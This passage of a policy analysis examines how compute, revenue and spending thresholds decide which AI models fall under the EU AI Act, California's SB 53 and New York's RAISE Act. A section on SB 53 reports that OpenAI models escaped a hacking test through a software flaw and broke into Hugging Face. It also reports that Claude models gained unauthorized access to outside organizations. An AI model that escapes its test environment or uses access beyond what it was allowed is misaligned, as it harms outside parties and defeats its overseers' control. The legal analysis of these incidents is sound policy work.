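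The EU uses its lower threshold, 10^23 operations, to help identify general-purpose models. The AI Act defines these models by their ability to perform many distinct tasks, and the Commission wanted a number that small developers could check easily. It first proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It then raised the figure because its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and nonprofits, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The threshold is only an indication, so a model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model qualifies even below 10^23.

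New York's threshold originally differed from California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted a model as a frontier model if it took more than 10^26 operations to train and its compute cost more than $100 million. It also counted a smaller model trained on the outputs of such a model, a technique called distillation, if the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 after agreeing changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment removed both the cost requirement and the rule on distilled models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

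Deleting the cost floor and deleting the distillation rule had opposite effects on coverage. The bill priced compute at average US cloud rates at the start of training. On H100 chips at half their peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, which would cost $168 million at $3 an hour but only $84 million at $1.50. With the cost floor in place, falling prices could have exempted equally capable models from the law. Removing the floor prevents this. Removing the distillation rule narrows the law. If a developer had distilled the example model from a frontier model, the original bill would have covered it, since its compute would have cost about $20 million at $3 an hour. The amended Act does not cover it, because its 1.2 × 10^25 operations are well below 10^26.

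Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a bipartisan pair of House members proposed barring states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." This could make the state definitions irrelevant during that period. Since the federal draft uses the same 10^26 threshold, the change would affect who enforces it more than which models cross it.

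### What goes into the total

The state laws list the stages of training that count but give no accounting rules, and they do not mention synthetic data, teacher models or failed runs. The European Commission covers all three. Its general rule, with several exceptions, is that providers should count any compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

Synthetic data is material that another AI model has written. If the data is private, the provider must count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for any data it discarded. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, since it needed all of them to find the 10. If the data is publicly accessible, the provider counts none of this compute, because it may be impossible to distinguish the data from other public text.

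Only part of the compute behind a distilled model counts toward the threshold. The provider can leave out the compute used to train the teacher, but it must include the compute the teacher used to write private training data. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion active parameters writes 5 trillion tokens, which takes 5 × 10^24 operations. The provider then trains a student with 50 billion parameters on those tokens and 15 trillion others, which takes another 6 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold. If the synthetic data were public, the total would drop to 6 × 10^24. Neither total includes the compute used to train the teacher, which may have taken many times more than training the student.

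*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* objects to leaving out the teacher model's training when counting the compute used for a distilled model. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. According to the paper, V3 owed much of its capability to distillation from another DeepSeek model, R1, and the reported figure did not include R1's training. A law that allowed such exclusions would encourage developers to move more of their spending into exempt activities.

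Failed work is also mostly exempt in the EU. Providers need not count experiments that only taught their staff something, such as research that led to a more efficient training method or an abandoned attempt at synthetic data. They can also leave out compute used to evaluate the model, to test whether people can make it misbehave, and to train separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. But a developer that builds a model by merging the parameters of several others must count the training of all of them.

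### One model with two totals

Suppose a developer trains a model with 250 billion active parameters on 55 trillion tokens. The formula gives 8.25 × 10^25 operations, below the 10^26 threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

The developer's chips, however, may have performed more operations than that. Each forward pass produces intermediate results that the chips use again when they adjust the parameters. Storing these results takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete them and calculate them a second time. Recalculating them for the whole model adds about two operations per parameter for each token, which raises the total from six to eight. The chips then perform 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which puts the same model above the threshold.

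It is defensible to count training compute with or without recomputation. The Frontier Model Forum's accounting guidance and the EU guidelines both leave it out, which makes sense for estimating capability, since repeating a calculation doesn't make the model more capable. But the state laws' thresholds are based on how much computing power the developer used to train the model, and the chips did perform the extra operations. *Practical Principles* favors counting them and criticizes the Forum's rules as loopholes. A developer could also include or exclude recomputation by accident through its choice of measuring method, because multiplying parameters by tokens gives the lower total and counting every operation its chips performed gives the higher one.

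### Seven principles for counting

*Practical Principles* proposes seven rules to make such disputes rarer. They apply to cost as well as compute and are meant to prevent gaming without discouraging safety work. The table compares them with the EU guidelines, the most detailed official rules under any of the laws above.

| Principle | EU practice |
|---|---|
| 1. Count everything the developer spends on the project, including teacher models and discarded versions | Counts private synthetic data, but not the training of teachers or failed experiments |
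| 2. Leave out open resources that the developer obtained free from others | Leaves out public synthetic data, but counts the training of existing models whose parameters the developer reuses |
| 3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Leaves out evaluations, but counts any training that changes the model, even for safety |
| 4. Allow reasonable estimates | Allows a 30% margin |
| 5. Require itemized reports that an auditor can check | Requires a figure and a description of the method |
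| 6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough | Uses compute only |
| 7. Update thresholds and accounting standards regularly | Lets the Commission change both, without a fixed schedule |

Some of these principles need exceptions. A developer could exploit the second by publishing a half-finished model and treating it as a free public resource. The paper therefore suggests that regulators might still count anything the same developer released in roughly the six months before the project began. The third could be abused in a similar way, because safety training often also makes a model more useful. Developers claiming this exemption would have to show that the work reduced risk without adding capability.

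The first principle is the hardest to apply because a company's basic research may contribute to many models, and it isn't clear how much of it to count toward each. *Practical Principles* accepts that some ambiguity will remain and relies on the itemized reports described in the fifth principle to make developers explain their choices. Without those reports, a regulator would see a single number and could not tell which activities the developer had left out.

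No law in the comparison follows the sixth principle. New York's original bill measured both operations and compute cost, but it covered only models that exceeded both thresholds, so a developer could avoid coverage by staying under either one. A separate Illinois bill, which would protect developers from some liability if they published safety protocols, comes closer. It defines a frontier model as one that takes more than 10^26 operations or costs more than $100 million in compute.

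### When another company modifies a model

Developers often start from someone else's model, particularly if its parameters are public. The European Commission treats a developer who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risks. Otherwise, a student who fine-tunes a model over a weekend would have the same duties as a firm that rebuilds it. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

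For the example model of 1.2 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 4 × 10^24, or about 6.7 trillion additional tokens of training. Few companies currently modify another company's model on this scale, and the Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed limit would have allowed much less retraining of large models than of small ones.

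A company that crosses the limit takes on documentation duties only for its own changes. But if the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to be one too. The company must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce the new model's risks, because the original provider could not have foreseen them.

The rule depends on the original model's training compute, which its developer may keep secret. If the modifying company neither knows this figure nor can estimate it, the Commission replaces the usual limit with a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. This limit can be far stricter than the usual one. If the original model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, a company that knew this could use almost 1.7 × 10^26 before becoming a provider, about fifty times as much as a company that did not know the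 figure and could not estimate it.

Two companies can also cross the EU threshold together without either one crossing it alone. Suppose one trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another, knowing this figure, adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. On these criteria, neither would have to notify the Commission, because the first company stayed below 10^25 and the second used less than a third of the original amount. The one-third rule is only an indication, and the Commission could still treat the second company as a provider if its changes were significant enough.

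The state laws have no equivalent fraction. Under SB 53, a modified model's compute includes the original training run, so a lightly fine-tuned copy of a frontier model could itself count as a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The most natural reading is that a company that fine-tunes a model is not a frontier developer unless its own training used more than 10^26 operations. New York's amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) has the same two definitions and leaves the same question open to interpretation.

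### Compute used to run a model

None of these laws counts the compute used for inference, the process by which a finished model answers questions. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the UK's emerging code of practice attached no duty to inference. The definitions in the three state laws also cover only training.

Inference compute counts toward the EU total only when the output becomes private training data. The example model performs 2 × 10^24 operations to generate 10 trillion tokens. Its developer counts none of these operations if the tokens are generated for customers, but counts all of them toward a new model if it keeps the tokens private and trains the new model on them.

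The omission of inference compute matters because using more of it can make a model more capable. A developer can let the model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that does much more work per question. If the developer of the example model had it attempt every problem 1,000 times, it would use 1,000 times as much compute per problem, but the total counted toward the threshold would stay at 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

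## Which models a compute threshold misses and which it catches needlessly

The case for compute begins with scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers train them with more computation. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *D*^0.28.

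Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and *N* and *D* again stand for parameters and training tokens. If a developer divides its compute well between model size and training data, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above 1.69. Models with lower loss generally do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so Heim and Koessler treat compute as a rough but usable guide to what a model can do.

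They also see two practical advantages. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, and a high threshold spares small developers. At $3 per chip-hour, a final training run of 10^25 operations costs about $17 million and one of 10^26 costs ten times as much, so a university group is unlikely to cross either threshold by accident.

However, the formula describes only one way of training. A developer with better data or a better design can reach the same loss with less compute. Loss also doesn't show which abilities a model has.

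### Frontier models below the threshold

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of them had advanced the frontier. He gave no figures for individual models, so outsiders cannot tell which were below California's threshold or by how much.

Anthropic is presumably still a frontier developer under SB 53, since McCandlish said "most" and not "all". But the main duties apply model by model. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the requirements for a safety framework, a transparency report at release, summaries of risk from internal use and reports of critical safety incidents all concern "frontier models". Anthropic has none of these duties for a Claude model below 10^26 operations, although the law encourages it to report incidents anyway. Anthropic already publishes long safety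 reports on its models, so the public may lose little for now, but the state cannot require those reports for models below the threshold.

The statute's goal is for "frontier model" to apply to models at the frontier, and by that standard the threshold misses the Claude models that advanced it. Whether those models are also dangerous depends on what each one can do, which can't be determined from McCandlish's statement.

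OpenAI, like Anthropic, has improved its models without a larger training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had found that more reinforcement learning on a smaller model improved results faster than another very large pre-training run. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that more than a year later, at Anthropic at least, a very large run was still not the usual way to produce a leading model.

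When California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and warned that smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same compute threshold. In the bill's findings, the legislature conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. It did not mention that large companies might build frontier models below the threshold.

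### SB 53 and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one already public and one unreleased, escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to Hugging Face figures in the California Assembly's background paper for a hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

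SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this, but accounts of the reason differ. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the incident did not meet the law's "reporting threshold", which is easy to confuse with the compute threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules. It also describes OpenAI's request that the law cover models still in training or evaluation, which makes it sound as if the law did not apply because the models were still being tested.

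The statute's definition of a critical safety incident is a better guide. It has four branches.

| Type of incident | What must also be true | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them | Death or bodily injury results | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm results; the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No reported harm on this scale |
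| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results | No reported injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to elicit the behavior, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The third branch describes the event best, but it doesn't apply because nobody was hurt. The fourth doesn't require an injury. The models got around OpenAI's controls by exploiting an unknown flaw in the software that connected their test environment to the internet. The state could argue that a test of hacking skills is not a test designed to make a model deceive its own developer. OpenAI could answer that exploiting a software flaw isn't deception, and that the break-in did not show a materially higher risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage.

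Some of the confusion comes from summaries that omit this fourth branch. The hearing paper describes the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) likewise ties the duty to injuries or damages.

The definition of an incident alone therefore excluded the break-in from the reporting duty. The compute threshold may also have excluded it, but none of these accounts gives the two models' training compute. Models were not exempt just for being unreleased, because the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Being unreleased could matter only for a model still in training, which might not yet have passed 10^26 operations.

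SB 1047, the vetoed bill, helps separate the two explanations. It also set its threshold at 10^26 operations, together with a cost of more than $100 million. But its definition of a safety incident included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of controls, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. There would have been a much stronger case for reporting the July break-in under that bill, with the same compute threshold. Lowering SB 53's threshold to 10^25 without changing its definition of an incident would probably have made no difference.

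The state has since acted on that reading. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in under California's general law against unfair business practices (*‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026). Two days later the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Singer and colleagues also say California still has to secure fuller reporting of serious incidents.

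After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. If those models were among the ones trained with less than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report the incidents even if someone had been hurt.

### Why the same ability takes less compute each year

Better algorithms are the longest-running cause of misses. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months for language models released between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is close to a threefold fall each year.

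If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a developer can match a model at the original threshold with

10^26 / *g*^*t*

operations. With *g* = 3 and *t* = 3, that is 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24.

| Fall in compute needed | Matches 10^26 after one year | Matches 10^26 after three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold a year (halves every 14 months) | 5.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
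| 2.8-fold a year (halves every 8 months) | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| Threefold a year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 5.3-fold a year (halves every 5 months) | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6.8 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |
| Tenfold a year (hypothetical) | 10^25 | 10^23 | 1 year |

The last row allows for faster progress since 2023, when the data end. Even without that row, the three-year figures differ by a factor of about 25. A legislature that wanted the threshold to track a fixed level of ability couldn't just write a schedule of reductions into the statute, because it wouldn't know how fast the threshold should fall.

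Training efficiency can rise faster between individual models than these averages indicate. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations of training compute, almost four times the EU threshold of 10^25. That December, DeepSeek released V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the threshold. The threshold therefore covers Llama 3.1 405B but misses V3, even though V3 scored higher on most of the tests DeepSeek published.

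This pair shows an elevenfold difference in five months, but that can't be reliably converted to an annual rate, because Llama uses all of its parameters for every token, which was already a compute-heavy design in 2024. V3 also gained part of its ability through distillation from R1.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 compared distillation with large-scale reinforcement learning, starting from the same 32-billion-parameter model. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved 47% of the problems on a US mathematics competition for high school students. The distilled model, which was fine-tuned on examples that R1 had helped to produce, solved 73%.

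A developer can also use more compute when the model answers. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model solved 74% of the problems in the same competition with one attempt at each. When OpenAI generated 1,000 attempts at each problem and used a scoring program to choose among them, the model solved 93%. Generating 1,000 answers to every question would be too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but an attacker looking for a flaw in one piece of software may need only one good answer.

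However, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that better algorithms help large developers too. Small developers gain abilities that used to be out of reach, while large developers use the same improvements to reach new abilities first. If so, a threshold that covers only the largest training runs still catches each dangerous ability when it first appears, and the government has some time to prepare before that ability spreads to smaller developers.

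The argument holds only if the most capable models are the ones trained with the most compute. McCandlish's disclosure casts doubt on this, because some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were below the threshold. In those cases, there may have been no earlier model above 10^26 operations to serve as a warning.

### Biological design models

Some models may never need much compute to be dangerous. Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to predict what a protein does or to design a new one. A few of these abilities could also help someone make a pathogen more harmful.

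RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading tools in their 2025 *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*. They placed 13 of them (23%) in the group of greatest concern for misuse. Eight of those 13 were fully open, so anyone could download and modify them. The ratings are expert judgments about what a tool might contribute to misuse, not records of actual misuse.

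Evo 2, a large DNA model from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. That comes to about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly a forty-fifth of California's threshold. Most biological tools are much smaller than Evo 2.

SB 53 would leave out most of these tools even if its compute threshold were far lower, because it defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set and adaptable to many different tasks. A model that only designs proteins is hard to fit into that definition. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the states did not copy it. Evo 2 exceeds that threshold more than twentyfold.

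A separate threshold for biological models misses fewer dangerous tools, but it still sorts them by the size of their training run. In the RAND Europe index, 44 of the 57 leading tools were outside the group of greatest concern. A compute figure doesn't measure which organisms a biological model's data cover or what its users can ask it to design, and the model's danger depends heavily on both.

### How many models the thresholds catch

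By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were trained with over 10^25 operations. Developers announced about two such models a month during 2024. For the higher threshold of 10^26, Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models by 2026 and 200 or more by 2030. The Center for Data Innovation cites the 2030 projection in its case against California's law.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 paper by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, similarly forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. It also forecasts that the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far will stay nearly constant, at 14 to 16 a year. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more models behind this leading group.

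Both forecasts extrapolate from past growth in training compute. If developers keep releasing leading models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as Anthropic did in 2026, fewer models will cross the threshold than forecast. California's threshold would then produce fewer false alarms than its critics expect and more misses.

### Harmless models and outdated ones

Critics of compute thresholds tend to count as false alarms both models that took a lot of compute but were never dangerous and capable models that are only being used harmlessly. FBM's *California’s New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a law firm's summary of the state working group's report, contrasts a large model used only for business analytics with a smaller one that helps to design malware. SB 53 already excludes a large model that can do nothing except analytics, because it isn't a foundation model. A general-purpose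 model used for analytics is a harder case, because it is harmless only while its users keep to that purpose and nobody steals it.

A large model can also be harmless because its developer trained it inefficiently. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, emphasized such cases in a 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed the next year. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters as Llama, but its training took only about five times as much compute (3.8 × 10^24 operations against 7.2 × 10^23), because Falcon trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion. The laws set their thresholds in compute, so the example is less striking than the parameter counts suggest.

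Hooker's broader argument doesn't depend on this example. She finds no evidence that risk changes at any particular amount of compute, and thinks people are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale. She concludes that compute thresholds, as governments have designed them, will probably fail to reduce risk. Her first point is weaker than it seems. If danger rises gradually with compute, a threshold can still help decide whom to examine, just as a minimum driving age can be useful even though people don't suddenly become careful drivers at sixteen. Her claim that the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing is a stronger objection, because a number chosen carefully today may be a poor one by the time a court enforces it.

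The second group consists of former frontier models. Llama 3.1 405B is still above the EU threshold, though many newer and cheaper models are better. Whether it is caught needlessly depends on what the threshold is for. If the purpose is to watch the most advanced models, as SB 53's findings suggest, an outdated model no longer belongs under the law, and the threshold should rise as the frontier advances.

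If the purpose is to catch dangerous abilities, age alone is no reason to exempt a model. A model that could help a novice make a weapon when it came out can still do so three years later. But overseeing it may by then prevent little harm, because a dozen other models may offer the same help and defenders may have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. A regulator would have to check both possibilities before treating the old model as harmless, and a count of models above a threshold shows neither.

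### The dispute over a threshold of 10^25

In late 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal law on AI safety, and the company proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that leading models now take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. The rules would therefore reach developers of much weaker systems. Sacks argued that this might give large laboratories an advantage, because they could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than smaller firms and independent developers.

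McCandlish's disclosure, made within days of these remarks, is the strongest evidence on Anthropic's side. It is compatible with Sacks's figure, because the largest models could be near 10^27 while most others are far smaller. In that case, however, a law aimed only at models near 10^27 would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold of 10^25 would presumably catch more of them, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how many without figures for each model.

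Sacks's concern about cost is more convincing for small companies than for individuals. Someone who can't spend roughly $10 million or more on a single training run will not reach 10^25 operations alone. A startup with venture funding might, and a fixed compliance cost would take a larger share of its budget than of Anthropic's. Independent developers who fine-tune other people's models would have reason to worry if the law counted the original model's compute as part of theirs. The type of duty also matters. A short registration form would hardly affect a startup's ability to compete with a large laboratory, but yearly outside audits could.

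The two sides also measure the threshold against different things. Sacks is right that 10^25 is very low compared with the largest models of 2026, but it is not very low compared with the ability that lawmakers first had in mind. If the compute needed for a given ability has fallen threefold a year since President Biden's order of October 2023, then in December 2026 a developer would need only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to match what took 10^26, the order's threshold, when Biden signed it. On that estimate, Anthropic's proposed threshold would still be about three times the compute needed.

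## Revenue, spending and number of users

Legislators who share Sacks's concern for small companies often add a test of size, based on revenue, spending or number of users. One reason is that small companies are less able to pay for compliance. If a duty costs $2 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 0.4% of that revenue on it, while a company with $5 million spends 40%. Exempting the smaller company also protects competition. A user count instead measures how many people a failure could affect.

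Revenue, spending and number of users are not direct measures of danger. The number of users comes closest, because a fault in a chatbot with 100 million users can hurt far more people than the same fault in one with a thousand. But if the worry is that someone will use a model to build a weapon, one user is enough. Revenue is less closely related to danger, since a company can earn a lot from a weak model or nothing from a strong one.

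### How SB 53 counts revenue

California's revenue test applies only to a company that is already a frontier developer under the compute test. The calculation starts with gross revenue, which is total sales before costs. Money from investors doesn't count, so a laboratory can raise billions and still have no revenue. A company that sells $600 million of services and loses $2 billion still meets the test, because losses aren't subtracted. The definition isn't limited to sales of AI or to sales in California.

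The company then adds the revenue of its affiliates, which are the companies that control it, those it controls, and any others under the same control. Suppose a laboratory has sales of $40 million, its parent has $300 million and a sister company has $200 million. The total is $540 million, so the laboratory is a large frontier developer although no company in the group reaches $500 million alone. The revenue of an investor with a minority stake and no control is not counted. Without the affiliate rule, a corporation could escape the test by putting its models in a subsidiary that sells nothing. Google DeepMind's revenue, for example, is counted with that of the rest of Alphabet, which had revenue of $350 billion in 2024.

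Total revenue must exceed $500 million in the preceding calendar year, so a company's revenue status stays the same all year, even if its sales change. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 11 legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the duties of companies above and below the threshold.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Only above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
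| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Report when releasing a model | Basic facts, such as languages, intended uses and restrictions | Also summarize assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Risks from internal use | No duty | Send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
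| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
| Misleading statements | Make none about catastrophic risk | Also make none about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | Do not retaliate against safety staff who report certain dangers or violations | Also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to those who use it |

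The enacted law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation also applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but does not face that penalty.

### From $100 million to $500 million

SB 53 had no revenue test when it reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025. The committee's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53* and dated July 16, quoted the state working group's view that compute may work best as an inexpensive first filter. In response, Senator Wiener agreed to limit the bill to developers that also had more than $100 million in revenue. This didn't really address the working group's concern, because an added condition could not extend the bill to dangerous models below the compute threshold. It did serve the committee's other stated aim of not overburdening small startups.

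The committee took the figure from Anthropic, which had published a proposal for transparency rules nine days earlier. Anthropic had suggested thresholds of around $100 million in revenue or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The committee's amendment used only the revenue figure, so it left out any laboratory that spent heavily but had little revenue.

Amendments on September 5 raised the figure, which one company had suggested, to $500 million. The increase was a political concession. The committee's second analysis lists it among changes meant "to address opposition concerns", along with removing independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The industry groups Chamber of Progress and Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell,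 2025) also reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law.

The September amendments gave every frontier developer the lighter duties in the table. The July version would have placed no duties on developers with revenue below $100 million, however much compute they used. The amendments also exempted companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million from the heavier duties.

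### Which companies the revenue test catches

Suppose each company below began its first training run above 10^26 operations in June 2026. All would become frontier developers on the day the run started, but not all would become large frontier developers.

| Company | Revenue | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, a US laboratory | No product on sale as of April 2025 | Not until the January after a year with more than $500 million in sales |
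| Z.ai, a Chinese open-weight developer | 312 million yuan (about $43 million) in 2024 | Not unless its sales grew more than elevenfold in 2025 |
| Alibaba, a Chinese retail and technology group | $137 billion in the year to March 2025 | From the day the run starts |
| Walmart, a US retailer | $681 billion in the year to January 2025 | From the day the run starts |
| An invented startup | $480 million in 2025, $900 million in 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |

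Safe Superintelligence is the most worrying case. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started the company in 2024 and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 investors had given it about $3 billion. If it kept to that plan, it could train an extremely capable model and use it internally for years without sending California any summary of the risks. The state wants these summaries because serious risks may appear before a model's release, so they would be most useful from a laboratory that releases nothing.

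Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, so their models can spread widely without bringing in much revenue. SB 53's definitions don't exempt foreign companies, although California might struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States. Alibaba passes the revenue test mainly because of its shopping business, while Z.ai would probably fail it even with an equally capable model. The affiliate rule could matter for DeepSeek, whose founder also controls High-Flyer, a hedge fund that reportedly manages around $10 billion. If a fund of that size returns 25% in a year and keeps a fifth of the gains, it earns $500 million, which is enough to bring DeepSeek to the revenue threshold even with no sales of its own.

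So far, the compute test has probably mattered more for these developers. By the usual formula, training Alibaba's largest open Qwen3 model of 2025 took about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of California's threshold, and training DeepSeek-V3 took fewer.

Walmart's revenue is more than 1,300 times the limit, so only the compute test exempts it. Requiring firms to meet both tests largely resolves the working group's concern about huge firms that are only experimenting with AI. Walmart builds a family of language models called Wallaby for its own use, but a model that handles only shopping might not count as a foundation model even if it were much larger. If Walmart trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, there would be no reason to assume it was safer than an AI laboratory's model.

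The invented startup shows how long the calendar-year rule can delay coverage. Its monthly sales rise in equal steps from $5 million in January 2025 to $75 million in December. In December it could advertise a "run rate" of $900 million, the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. But its actual sales for 2025 are $480 million, so it has none of the heavier duties in 2026.

Anthropic grew even faster, but its revenue had passed the threshold by the time the law took effect. The company reported a run rate of about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and more than $5 billion that August. OpenAI is a clearer example of a company the revenue test would have missed, had the test existed earlier. It released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, in March 2023, and had reportedly taken in less than $30 million the year before. Outside estimates also put GPT-4 below 10^26 operations, so OpenAI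 would have met neither of California's thresholds.

### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want company size, preferably measured by spending, to replace training compute as the main trigger. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Unlike a revenue test, a spending test could cover a laboratory with no sales. Including planned spending also avoids most of the delay in the startup example.

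Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier AI developer is more like a bank than a drug. Regulators can approve each drug separately because its risks don't usually change after it leaves the factory. They supervise the bank itself because a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. At an AI developer, someone may steal the secret of a new training method, or an employee may sabotage the systems that check models for danger, and neither risk is a property of any one model. Dozens of small models working together may also be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is far below a compute threshold.

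Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect company-based rules to be easier to write. A law that requires a report for each new model has to define when a modified model becomes new. A law aimed at the company can instead require it to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in any of its models. They also expect such a trigger to need fewer updates, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

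This approach would have helped with the Claude models that used fewer than 10^26 operations. Under a purely entity-based law, Anthropic's duties could extend to all its models.

The disadvantage is that some of a company's products can be far more dangerous than others. A developer may sell both a leading general-purpose model and a small one that only transcribes meetings. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition of research leaves narrow systems out of the spending total, but a company that passes the spending threshold for other reasons might still have to examine them. The regular reports Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would limit this burden, since a company would have little to report about a harmless product. However, the regulator would then depend heavily on the company's judgment of which products were harmless.

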